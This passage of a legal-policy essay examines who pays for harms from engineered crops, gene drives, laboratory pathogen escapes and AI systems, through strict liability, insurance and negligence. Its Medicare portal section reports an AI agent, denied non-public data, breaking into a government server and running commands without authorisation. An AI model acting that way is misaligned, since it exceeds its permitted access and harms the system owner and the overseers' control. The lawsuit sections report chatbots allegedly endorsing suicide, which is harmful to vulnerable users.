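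The state of Saxony-Anhalt challenged the rules on neighbours, and other rules on growing engineered crops, as an unjustified burden on farmers who wanted to grow the crops. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the rules on 24 November 2010. It accepted that they served legitimate aims, including protecting other farmers' livelihoods and consumers' freedom to choose, and held that the legislature did not have to wait for scientific proof that the crops were dangerous.

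Marsh might have lost even under this law, because liability depends on what labelling law allows, not on how a private certifier reads its own rules. In 2009 Germany banned the only engineered maize its farmers were growing, so the law has had little to apply to, and nobody knows whether farmers would have planted more carefully under it or given up the crop. Critics expected them to give it up, since a small farm could owe compensation to several neighbours even if it had followed the rules.

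### Gene-edited crops

A rule like Germany's protects farmers only if the law classes the neighbour's crop as genetically modified, and new laws are narrowing that class. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on plants made with new genomic techniques, mainly gene editing. It treats plants largely like conventional ones if their genetic changes are limited in number and could also have come from conventional breeding. Their seed needs a label, but food made from them does not.

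Such plants would probably also fall outside liability rules written for genetically modified organisms. A farmer who lost sales because of a neighbour's gene-edited wheat would then have to prove negligence or nuisance, as Marsh tried to. The farmer could also have difficulty proving where the wheat came from, because a small edit can look exactly like a natural mutation.

On the other hand, fewer farmers should lose sales in the first place. The agreement keeps these plants out of organic farming, but technically unavoidable traces would not put an organic farmer in breach of the rules. This narrows what counts as contamination, which works as long as buyers accept the new definition. The Viptera case shows how expensive it can be when a large foreign buyer does not.

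New Zealand has a narrower strict liability provision. Since 2003, anyone who breaks its rules on new organisms has had to pay for the resulting loss even if they took reasonable care, but a grower who follows the rules is not liable under that provision. The government introduced a Gene Technology Bill in December 2024 to replace those rules and exempt some gene-edited organisms from regulation, and a parliamentary committee reported on it in October 2025. Organic growers objected that they would bear the cost of contamination. They have a point about any liability law that depends on a breach, because each exemption removes rules that someone could be held liable for breaking.

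### Gene drives

An ordinary engineered gene passes to about half of an animal's offspring. A gene drive copies itself so that nearly all of them inherit it, and it can spread through a wild population even if it makes the animals less fertile. Researchers at Target Malaria, a non-profit consortium, hope to use one to suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria in Africa. Nobody had released a gene drive into the wild by the end of 2025. Burkina Faso halted the group's work there in August 2025, after the group released modified mosquitoes that did not carry a drive.

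If one country released a gene-drive mosquito and it flew into another that had joined the Supplementary Protocol, the treaty would probably apply, because it covers unintentional and illegal crossings. Establishing damage would be harder. The project would aim to make the mosquito disappear, and the second country would have to decide whether that was an "adverse effect" when it might also save thousands of lives. If a bird or fish that ate the mosquitoes then declined, the case for damage would be stronger, but someone would have to separate the effect of the drive from that of weather and pesticides.

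It is also unclear who would control an organism designed to spread on its own. National law could name the developer or the permit holder, both on the treaty's list, but a research consortium might have few assets beyond its grant funding. Restoring the mosquito might require releasing a second gene drive to undo the first. Scientists have proposed this, but nobody has tried it in the wild.

Strict liability alone would suit Target Malaria's project poorly. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, but those who benefited from the gene drive would pay the consortium nothing, so it would face the full cost of an accident with no revenue to offset it. This is an extreme case of the outside benefits that Shavell would handle with a subsidy. The governments and foundations that want the mosquito released could provide that subsidy by paying into a compensation fund before the release, and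 neighbouring countries could claim on the fund directly.

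## Who would pay for an outbreak that began in a laboratory?

Laboratories and vaccine factories try to contain their microbes, whereas farmers plant engineered crops outdoors on purpose. When containment fails, people who had nothing to do with the work tend to bear most of the loss.

### Pirbright and Lanzhou

In August 2007 cattle on a farm in Surrey, England, developed foot-and-mouth disease, a viral infection of livestock. The strain matched one in use a few miles away at Pirbright, where a publicly funded research institute shared a site with the vaccine company Merial. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from badly maintained drains, and that vehicles had then carried contaminated soil off the site. The disease reached eight farms and cost the government about £47 million and the livestock industry about £100 million.

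Investigators could not tell whether the virus came from the institute or from Merial, and nobody was prosecuted. The government compensated farmers for the animals it slaughtered. Other farmers bore the cost of restrictions on their business, and consumers paid more for food, as Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie explain in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (2017).

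Some farmers sued, but in 2009 the High Court rejected the claims of those whose animals had never caught the disease, because their losses were purely financial. An English judge had reached the same result in *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966), where auctioneers had lost business when cattle markets closed after an earlier alleged escape from Pirbright. *Rylands v Fletcher* did not help the auctioneers either, because the virus had not escaped onto their land. Strict liability alone would therefore have done little for most of the people who lost money in 2007.

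In the summer of 2019 a factory making brucellosis vaccine for animals in Lanzhou, in north-western China, used expired disinfectant to treat its waste gas. Live bacteria drifted downwind and made people ill. By the end of November 2020 the authorities had found signs of infection in 10,528 people. Brucellosis rarely passes from person to person, so there was no epidemic, but the disease can cause fevers and joint pain that last for years.

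The factory belonged to a state-owned company. Regulators cancelled its brucellosis vaccine licences, and the company apologised and disciplined eight employees. It set aside an initial 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) for compensation. That is less than 1,000 yuan for each person who tested positive, though later payments may have raised the total. Officials investigated the source of the outbreak, so residents did not have to prove it. But residents depended on the state, which owned the company, to run the compensation scheme and pay for it.

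### Putting a price on a dangerous experiment

Neither of these microbes could have started a human pandemic, but the H5N1 bird flu viruses that two research groups described in 2012 possibly could. H5N1 often kills the people it infects but spreads poorly between them, and the researchers had altered it to pass through the air between ferrets. This was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Most such work is harmless, and the dispute is about the small part that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. In 2014 the American government paused funding for some of it and commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to estimate the risks and benefits.

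Gryphon quantified the risk of accidents but could describe the benefits only in words. To get around this, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016), in *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, proposed that an independent party estimate each project's expected harm and that the project be required to include that amount in its budget. Grant reviewers could then judge whether the science is worth the cost, as they always do.

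Under one version, legislators would make laboratories strictly liable for accidents in this kind of research and require them to buy insurance, up to a fixed limit, with the premium serving as the price of the risk. Many universities insure themselves, which works for a laboratory fire, but they could never pay for a pandemic. Under the other version, a public body would estimate the expected harm, convert deaths into money, and charge the laboratory that amount before it started work.

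The 2016 and 2017 papers set out the method without calculating a price. Snyder-Beattie had tried a rough version in a 2014 letter, which appears in the US National Institutes of Health's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022). He assumed a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident starting a flu pandemic that would infect 20% of the world and kill 0.05% of those infected. Such a pandemic would kill around 700,000 people, so his assumptions give about 70 expected deaths a year, but he put the figure at some 700.

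In the same collection, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health-security specialist Thomas Inglesby used accident records to estimate the risk of a pandemic starting in a laboratory. American laboratories working at the second-highest level of containment had reported four infections in fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. In models, the chance that an infected worker would set off a global outbreak was between 5% and 60%. Together, these figures give a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each laboratory-year. If the virus infected about a third of the world and killed between 1% and 60% of those infected, they calculated, the expected toll would be 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. They accepted that this could be too high, because laboratories that do this work take extra precautions and a virus that spreads between ferrets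 may not spread between people.

Gryphon's estimates, reported in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), were lower. They can be converted into a fee using the number of projects and the cost per death. The 2014 pause affected 18 NIH projects. *Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017) estimated that flu pandemics kill an average of 720,000 people a year over the long run and that pandemic risk costs about $500 billion a year, or roughly $700,000 per death.

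| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that an accident in US research of this kind starts a pandemic | 0.002% | 0.1% |
| Deaths in a pandemic from an escaped natural flu strain | 4 million | 80 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 80 | 80,000 |
| Expected deaths per project per year | about 4 | about 4,400 |
| Fee per project per year | about $3 million | about $3 billion |

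The range is wide, but even the low estimate is several times the size of a typical NIH research grant. If that estimate is roughly right, few of these projects would continue if they had to pay the fee, and a higher figure would barely change that conclusion.

Some researchers think even the low estimate is too high. The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose group made one of the ferret viruses, calculated that such work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, according to Selgelid (2016), *Gain-of-Function Research*. At that rate the fee would be under $2,000 a year even for a pandemic that killed 80 million people. The official who set the fee would in effect decide whether the research went ahead, which weakens the claim that the scheme leaves funding decisions to scientists. Farquhar and colleagues reply that funders already judge the risk, and that an explicit number at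 least lets people argue about it.

### When nobody can prove the source

Insurance pays only if someone can show which laboratory caused the outbreak. The fee still works if the source remains unknown, because the laboratory has already paid it.

The fee works only as a deterrent, though. At the low estimate, all 18 projects together would pay about $56 million a year. If a pandemic came in the tenth year, a fund holding those fees would contain about $560 million, while the deaths alone would be valued at around $2.8 trillion. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest giving the money to the agencies that would have to respond to the disaster, so victims would still depend on whatever help the government chose to offer.

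The origin of an outbreak may well remain unknown. The economist Sanjay Patnaik, opening the Brookings Institution's public discussion of biosafety, *Building Resilience* (2025), said that several institutions, including the FBI, thought a laboratory accident was the most likely cause of Covid-19. Two months later, an expert group at the World Health Organization concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not shared important data. No claimant could win on that evidence. The flu virus that spread from China and the Soviet Union in 1977 was nearly identical to strains from about 1950, so it had probably come from a freezer, but nobody has established whose.

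Identifying the laboratory may not be enough to hold it liable. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) mentions more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016. They include SARS infections linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing, and a smallpox outbreak linked to the University of Birmingham in the late 1970s. Investigators traced the Birmingham strain to a laboratory in the building where the victim, Janet Parker, worked. But prosecutors could not prove how the virus had reached her, and a court acquitted the university of breaking safety law.

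Legislators could shift the burden of proof, as Germany does for harm from engineered organisms. A laboratory that held a matching strain would have to pay unless it showed that the virus probably came from somewhere else. If two laboratories held the strain, as at Pirbright, they could be jointly and severally liable. But such a rule could reward a laboratory for keeping poor records and staying quiet about an infected worker, when an early warning might stop the outbreak. Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding insurers to raise premiums after a laboratory reports an accident. That would help with minor accidents, but a laboratory that feared it had started a pandemic would stand to lose far more than the cost of a higher premium.

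### Public laboratories and foreign governments

Governments own or fund many of the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens, and governments are hard to sue. In the United States, people injured by federal employees can claim under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Laird v Nelms* (1972) that the act does not allow strict liability, even for dangerous activities. The act also excludes claims over policy judgements, which might include the decision whether to do a risky experiment. A law that made laboratories strictly liable would therefore not apply to federal laboratories unless Congress waived their immunity. State universities often have some immunity as well.

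A foreign government is even harder to hold liable. Missouri sued China over Covid-19 in 2020. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that China's immunity barred the claims that it had allowed the virus to spread, and let Missouri pursue only its claim that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment. In 2025 a judge awarded the state about $24 billion on that claim after China refused to take part in the case. China rejected the judgment.

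The fee avoids some of this, because a government can charge its own laboratories through their budgets without anyone having to sue. The fee makes no difference abroad unless other governments agree to charge their laboratories too. As Roger Pielke points out in *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*, military and secret research would escape any such agreement. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that leading journals could demand proof of insurance before publishing certain papers. This would reach academics in any country who want to publish, but not scientists in secret programmes, who don't need to.

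### Misuse and benefits

Gryphon judged the risk of deliberate misuse to be about as serious as the risk of accidents, but insurance would cover only part of the misuse risk. *Requiring liability insurance for dual-use research with potentially catastrophic consequences*, the first version of the proposal, would make laboratories liable only for simple, direct consequences of their work. The laboratory that made a virus would pay if someone stole and released it, but not if a terrorist rebuilt it from a published paper.

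That is a sensible line for a court to draw, because proving that a particular paper helped a particular attacker would take years. But it leaves scientists with no financial reason to hold back a dangerous method. A fee could include the risk of misuse, which on Gryphon's view would roughly double the amounts in the table. This extra charge would be the part of the fee most open to political pressure, because it would be based on guesses about what terrorists want and can do.

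Defenders of the research object that it protects the public. In a 2014 letter, the coronavirus specialists Ralph Baric and Mark Denison wrote that researchers in their field had put surface proteins from animal viruses into the SARS virus. Tests in mice showed that existing SARS vaccines failed against some of the resulting strains. Baric and Denison argued that other methods could not have predicted this.

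Ramakrishnan's point about outside benefits applies here too, but the problem is less serious than for AI because public grants already fund most of these scientists. These grants are the subsidy that Shavell would combine with strict liability, and the committees that award them project by project can favour useful experiments. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would also increase research budgets so that the new charge did not shrink the field as a whole. Lipsitch and Inglesby add that the benefits of an experiment should be compared with what the same money could achieve through safer research. A ferret experiment might help scientists recognise dangerous flu strains in birds, but better surveillance might do the same without any risk of starting a pandemic.

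### Would anyone sell the insurance?

Farquhar and colleagues found no functioning market for this insurance in 2017. The possible losses are too large for any insurer, and the market may be too small to repay the cost of modelling them. A microbiologist quoted in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) thought that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the most worrying research, with only a handful in the United States. That gives insurers far fewer cases to learn from than Michigan's insurers had with thousands of leaking fuel tanks. Insurers also lacked agreed standards for judging a laboratory. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reported that companies raised this problem at a meeting in London in 2018, and NTI planned a working group to develop standards.

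The usual answer is to limit liability and, if necessary, subsidise the modelling. When Pielke asked two leaders in reinsurance, the business of insuring insurers, whether they could cover gain-of-function research, they said "sure", but only below the level that would threaten their survival. He compares the estimated $16 trillion in economic damage from Covid-19 with the $638 billion of capital that all reinsurers held in 2022. A limit of $10 billion would cover less than 0.1% of a disaster on that scale. It could still make a university much more careful, because almost no university could pay that much.

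Pielke thinks governments should consider forbidding research that proves uninsurable. But an insurer's refusal doesn't necessarily mean the work is too dangerous. The insurer may have decided that a dozen customers are too few to be worth the trouble, and outsiders can't tell which reason applied. The fee at least doesn't depend on anyone making a profit.

### What American policy requires

The United States controls research on dangerous pathogens through funding conditions. A new federal policy on this research was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told officials to revise or replace that policy within 120 days, a deadline they missed. The order also suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready.

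The order creates a form of liability for the research, but victims would receive nothing from it. Institutions that take federal money for life sciences must agree that compliance with the order is material to the government's decision to pay them. An institution that falsely claimed to comply could owe up to three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. It could also lose federal funding for up to five years. These penalties can apply whether or not anyone falls ill, and an institution that followed every rule would owe nothing under the order even if it started an epidemic.

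Bills in Congress have taken a similar approach. Issues in Science and Technology's *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy* describes proposals for sweeping oversight of "high-risk life sciences". One of them, Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act of 2025, would require agencies to get an independent board's approval before funding such work, but would not give injured people a new right to compensation. A contributor to Issues in Science and Technology's *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety* supports a single national agency for biosafety and biosecurity, in line with a congressional commission's April 2025 recommendation. Such an agency could also calculate the fee, though its supporters do not intend it to.

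Liability has started to attract more attention from researchers. In *How Does and Should Tort Liability Affect High-Consequence Life Sciences Research?*, Anderson, Epstein and colleagues (2026) treat it as one way for governments to reduce the risk, but warn that little is known about whether it changes how scientists in this field behave.

None of these measures was designed for mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. Nobody has made such an organism. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural predators. They called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed that they would be safe. The executive order is mainly about making existing pathogens more dangerous, so it fits mirror life poorly.

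An outbreak of mirror bacteria would be unusually easy to trace to its source, since nature does not produce them and few laboratories would have the skill to. But if the warning is right, the damage could exceed what any insurer, industry or government could pay, and there might be few people left to compensate. A ban therefore looks much better than any liability rule for mirror life, and it would disrupt little for now because no company or laboratory yet depends on making mirror bacteria.

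## Are AI developers already strictly liable?

AI developers are mostly not strictly liable. Ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to them in the United States today, according to Ramakrishnan. But American judges developed strict liability case by case, and they could extend it to AI without new legislation. They could rule that developing or releasing a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity, an idea that has come mainly from law professors. They could also treat a model as a product, as a federal judge in Florida did in 2025, which would make its developer liable for defects.

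### Two tests for an abnormally dangerous activity

American judges usually take their test from one of two texts by the American Law Institute. Section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977) lists six factors:

1. a high risk of some harm to people, land or belongings
2. a likelihood that the harm will be great
3. the inability of reasonable care to eliminate the risk
4. how uncommon the activity is
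5. how unsuitable the activity is for the place where it happens
6. how far the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community

The judge, rather than the jury, weighs these together. One factor is rarely enough, but an activity need not satisfy all six.

The test in section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)* (2010) is shorter. An activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage.

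### A frontier model under each factor

Blasting causes damage fairly often but seldom on a catastrophic scale, whereas the main fear with frontier models is a small chance of an enormous disaster, such as an engineered pandemic. Under the commentary to section 520, the chance of harm can be comparatively slight if the possible harm is great enough, as with a nuclear explosion. The second factor therefore favours strict liability. The first is harder to establish, because nobody can calculate the chance of such a disaster and a judge may not accept researchers' forecasts as proof. Claimants can at least point to what the models can do. Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that one of its models had found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

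The third factor is central to Weil's case in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, since some risk remains however careful a developer is. Ramakrishnan's answer in the debate over negligence, that a developer can choose not to release the model, would not work here. If giving up an activity counted as reasonable care, reasonable care could eliminate the risk of blasting too, and no activity would be abnormally dangerous.

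A better objection is that many AI accidents will result from ordinary carelessness. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked a toxic chemical in a rail yard near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because careful handling could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough. A judge could reason the same way if a developer skipped a test that would have caught the problem.

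On the fourth factor, Weil thinks that training and deploying frontier models is clearly not in common usage, because it takes so much computing power. But under the commentary to the *Restatement (Third)*, running a town's gas mains is in common usage even if a single company does it, because the mains reach most homes. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users looks more like a gas main than like blasting. Training the model or running an experimental agent internally may still not be in common usage.

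The fifth factor was written for physical sites, such as an explosives store next to a school. It hardly fits a model that can do harm anywhere with an internet connection, although a judge might see connecting an untested agent to the open internet as similar to storing explosives near a school. The sixth factor favours developers because general-purpose models are useful to many people. A claimant would do better to define the activity narrowly, for example as releasing a model that can design pathogens.

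A judge using the six factors could therefore rule either way. The newer test helps claimants by omitting location and value to the community. But it requires that the risk remain even when everyone takes reasonable care, and someone who uses a model to build a weapon is not taking reasonable care. Deliberate misuse therefore seems to fall outside the newer test, so claimants could invoke it only for the risk that the model itself malfunctions.

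Weil considers the size of the remaining risk the key issue under the newer test, and has rejected a critic's claim that even Weil thinks advanced AI is very unlikely to qualify. Legal scholar Renee Henson's *"I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds"* (2024) defends strict liability for catastrophic harms on this ground. If the rule covered only catastrophes, a judge would not have to decide whether an ordinary chatbot is as dangerous as dynamite, because everyday injuries would be left to negligence.

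### Why a judge might refuse

Ramakrishnan thinks the way courts have applied these tests weakens the argument. First, they usually refuse to hold the sellers of dangerous things strictly liable. In *Burkett v Freedom Arms* (1985), a case against a gun manufacturer, Oregon's supreme court required the danger to lie in the activity itself rather than in someone's improper use of the product.

A developer whose customer misuses a model can make the same argument. It is most convincing for an open-weight model, because the developer loses control of the model once people download it, much as a dynamite maker loses control of dynamite once it is sold. It is weaker for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer carries out every request and can cut a customer off.

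Strict liability is also becoming less likely to apply to developers, because capable models are spreading and an activity in common usage can never be abnormally dangerous under the newer test. Ramakrishnan quotes the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who predicted in April 2026 that Chinese open-source models would match the hacking ability of his company's newest model within a year and a half. Strict liability could therefore stop applying just as the danger became widespread. The Privy Council avoided this result in *Rubis*, but American courts do not follow that decision.

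Judges would also have to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough for strict liability. As Ramakrishnan points out, the risk falls gradually from a model that can attack a power company on its own to one that can only find flaws in simple software. A legislature could still set a cut-off by listing capabilities or choosing a threshold, but this would be much harder for a judge, who sees one case at a time.

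Together, these obstacles make it unlikely that an American court will soon apply the rule to the public release of a chatbot. The best candidate for the rule is an experimental system that the developer itself runs.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Under product liability, the claimant has to show only that a defect in a product caused the injury, not that AI is exceptionally dangerous or uncommon. Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product.

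The first major ruling on chatbots followed the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies. The judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), she also held that the chatbot was a product, at least where the claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

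Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and four related ones in January 2026. No jury decided whether the chatbot was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges may find the ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

Courts disagree about whether other software is a product. Ramakrishnan notes that a Missouri appeals court treated the Lyft ride-hailing app as one in 2025. In 2023 a federal judge in California held that some features of social media platforms were products, while a state judge there held that the platforms were not, but let negligence claims continue. The disagreement in California matters most because most of the lawsuits against OpenAI are there.

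### *Raine v OpenAI* and the cases that followed

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their case is now part of a coordinated group in San Francisco, where the court brought together twelve lawsuits in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves.

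The coordinated cases were still at an early stage in August 2026, when Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lawyers to lead them, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. The campaign group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits in October.

If the judge treats ChatGPT as a product, California law will give the families an advantage. Under one of the state's tests for defective design, a family must prove that the design was a substantial factor in the death. OpenAI would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The jury would consider how likely and how serious the harm was, and whether a safer design was feasible.

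A suit over the death of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, shows how a lawyer might argue that a safer design was feasible. Her parents allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her seizure medication over about 25 days. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers point out that OpenAI's published rules prohibited its models from reproducing copyrighted text, whatever the user said, but treated medical advice less strictly. They argue that the company could have prohibited prescription advice in the same way.

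Even so, product liability would not remove the main dispute in *Raine*. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and also blames Adam's misuse of the product. It says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown signs of risk for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The family would have to address causation under any liability rule, just as Ms Russell did with her petrol.

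Ramakrishnan doubts that questions about design always suit AI. The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch a day before Google, which is a complaint about the company's conduct rather than the model's design. Developers also discover much of a model's behaviour after training it, rather than designing it in advance. A jury asked to compare the model with "an alternative design" could miss the more useful question of how much testing a careful company would have done.

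Product liability also leaves gaps. It generally covers only products sold or distributed commercially, so it would not apply to a model stolen from a badly protected server. It probably would not apply to an open-weight model released without a commercial motive either, or to an agent used only inside the developer's company. Negligence can cover all three cases.

### Inferring negligence from a malfunction

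Claimants in negligence have difficulty proving what went wrong inside the company. Ramakrishnan would deal with this by adapting an old rule of evidence called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not show what anyone inside had done, but the court let him win because barrels don't usually fall out of windows unless someone has been careless.

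Under Ramakrishnan's version, a claimant who proved that a model had plainly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury without other evidence of carelessness. The jury could find the developer negligent but would not have to, and the developer could respond with evidence of its testing and safeguards. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care.

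Ramakrishnan suggests two ways to define a malfunction. A court could ask whether the model did something seriously harmful that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or whether it violated a clear expectation of safety. A chatbot that urges a teenager to commit suicide would have malfunctioned, but one that suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis would not. Defining malfunctions this way would exclude many of the useful answers that strict liability might discourage.

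The rule would also help claimants who cannot find an expert. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them and may still own shares in those companies. Independent testers often depend on the same companies for access to the models.

But the inference is weaker for a product used on a very large scale. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, IBTimes UK reports. If each has one conversation a week, and a carefully tested model gives outrageous advice in one of every 100 million conversations, that would still happen about three times a week. A jury could infer little from one such conversation about whether the developer had been careless. It would again need experts to explain how often the model failed and how often a careful company's model would.

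The rule also would not help if a model did something that no known test could have detected, because a developer that showed this would probably win the case.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, as part of an internal test, OpenAI asked one of its agents to research public spending on medicine in Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). After failing to get non-public data from one government agency, it broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file.

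OpenAI had identified the incident by 12 August but did not tell the government until 10 September. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted any data. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

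OpenAI ran the agent itself and no user misused it, so there is no customer or attacker to blame. If American rules applied, the Australian government would have to prove the following.

| Rule | What the government would have to prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Running the agent was abnormally dangerous and caused physical harm | There was no obvious physical harm |
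| Product liability | OpenAI sold or distributed a defective product that caused physical harm | OpenAI used the agent only internally |
| Negligence | OpenAI owed the government a duty of care, and its carelessness caused the loss | The loss was probably only financial |
| Negligence with Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule | The agent plainly malfunctioned and caused a loss that negligence law covers | The loss was probably only financial |

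The government's main loss was presumably the cost of investigating the breach and securing its systems. American tort law usually gives no remedy for that cost if the intruder damaged nothing. In *Intel v Hamidi* (2003), California's supreme court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had sent mass emails to its staff, because the emails had not damaged its computers or stopped them working. The malfunction rule would not help, since it makes carelessness easier to prove but does not change which losses can be compensated.

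Ramakrishnan therefore also proposes that developers have a duty to take care not to create agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if people did them, even when the harm is purely financial. There is some precedent in *Moore Charitable Foundation v PJT Partners* (2023), where New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue a bank for carelessly supervising the employee responsible, although the victim had lost only money. A similar duty would give the Australian government a plausible claim for its costs.

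The choice of rule would matter much more if someone had been hurt. Suppose the agent had altered hospital records, and a patient had died after receiving the wrong drug. The usual objection to holding sellers strictly liable would not apply, because OpenAI was running the agent itself, like a firm that does its own blasting. A judge would still have to decide whether the activity was common. Many businesses run AI agents, but few run experimental ones without the usual safeguards. OpenAI could also argue that reasonable care would have eliminated the risk, for example by limiting the agent to approved websites. That argument would help it avoid strict liability, but it would come close to conceding a negligence claim by the patient's family.

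In an ordinary negligence case, the family would have to identify such a precaution and show that it would have prevented the death. Weil thinks many claims could fail on the second point, because it is hard to trace how a missing test or safeguard affected a model's behaviour. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules on causation once a claimant has strong evidence of carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. Her husband could not prove that the excess, rather than the drug itself, caused the disease, but the court held that the type of carelessness was enough to support that inference. If the malfunction rule also applied, the family could reach a jury by showing that the agent had broken into the system and changed the records.

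Australian law would most likely govern a claim, because the intrusion and the loss happened there. The government could not rely on *Rylands v Fletcher*, which Australia has abandoned. Australia's consumer law makes manufacturers strictly liable for some injuries and property damage caused by unsafe goods, including software, but OpenAI never supplied the agent to anyone. The government would therefore probably have to prove negligence.

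Australian courts sometimes compensate people for purely financial loss. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), a company had supplied diseased seed potatoes to one farm, and nearby growers lost the right to sell their potatoes to Western Australia. The High Court let them claim even though the disease had never reached their land, partly because they could not have protected themselves. The Medicare portal was an old system with a flaw that the government could have found and fixed, so OpenAI could argue that the government was much less vulnerable than the growers.

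Australian courts also accept inferences like the one in *Byrne v Boadle*, although judges there usually decide civil cases without a jury. The agent's behaviour might therefore be good evidence of carelessness, but the government would still have to persuade the judge that OpenAI had a duty to it to prevent the loss.

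## Who should pay when several companies had a hand in an AI system?

Suppose a large developer trains a general-purpose model. A ten-person start-up fine-tunes the model, or trains it further on the start-up's own data, and sells the result as a tool that recommends drug doses. A hospital buys the tool, which then recommends ten times the safe dose for a woman with weak kidneys. A pharmacist approves the dose without checking it, and the overdose leaves the patient on dialysis. Her losses come to $2 million.

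All three companies could have done better. The developer knew its model sometimes invents medical guidance. The start-up tested the tool on very few people with kidney disease, and the hospital gave its pharmacists too little time to check the recommendations. The developer and the hospital can each pay $2 million, but the start-up has $300,000 and no insurance.

A legislature could channel all liability to the developer. It could make the three companies jointly and severally liable, and let whichever one compensated the patient seek contributions from the others. It could make each company pay only for its share of the responsibility. Or it could hold the hospital, as the deployer, liable for the whole loss.

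Suppose a court would assign half of the responsibility to the start-up, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the developer. Leaving aside any contracts between the companies, the $2 million would then fall as follows.

| Rule | Developer | Start-up | Hospital | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All liability on the developer | $2m | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Joint and several liability | $680,000 | $300,000 | $1.02m | $0 |
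| Liability by share | $400,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 | $700,000 |
| All liability on the hospital | $0 | $0 | $2m | $0 |

The start-up cannot pay $700,000 of its share. Under joint and several liability, the developer and the hospital cover that amount in proportion to their own shares, whereas under liability by share the patient does not recover it.

Liability by share is also the hardest rule for the patient to use, because it requires working out how much each company contributed, and the three companies hold the evidence. Suing the hospital is much easier, because she knows which one treated her but may never have heard of the start-up or the developer. Joint and several liability lets her sue the hospital for the full amount and leaves the companies to settle how to divide it among themselves.

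### The cheapest precaution

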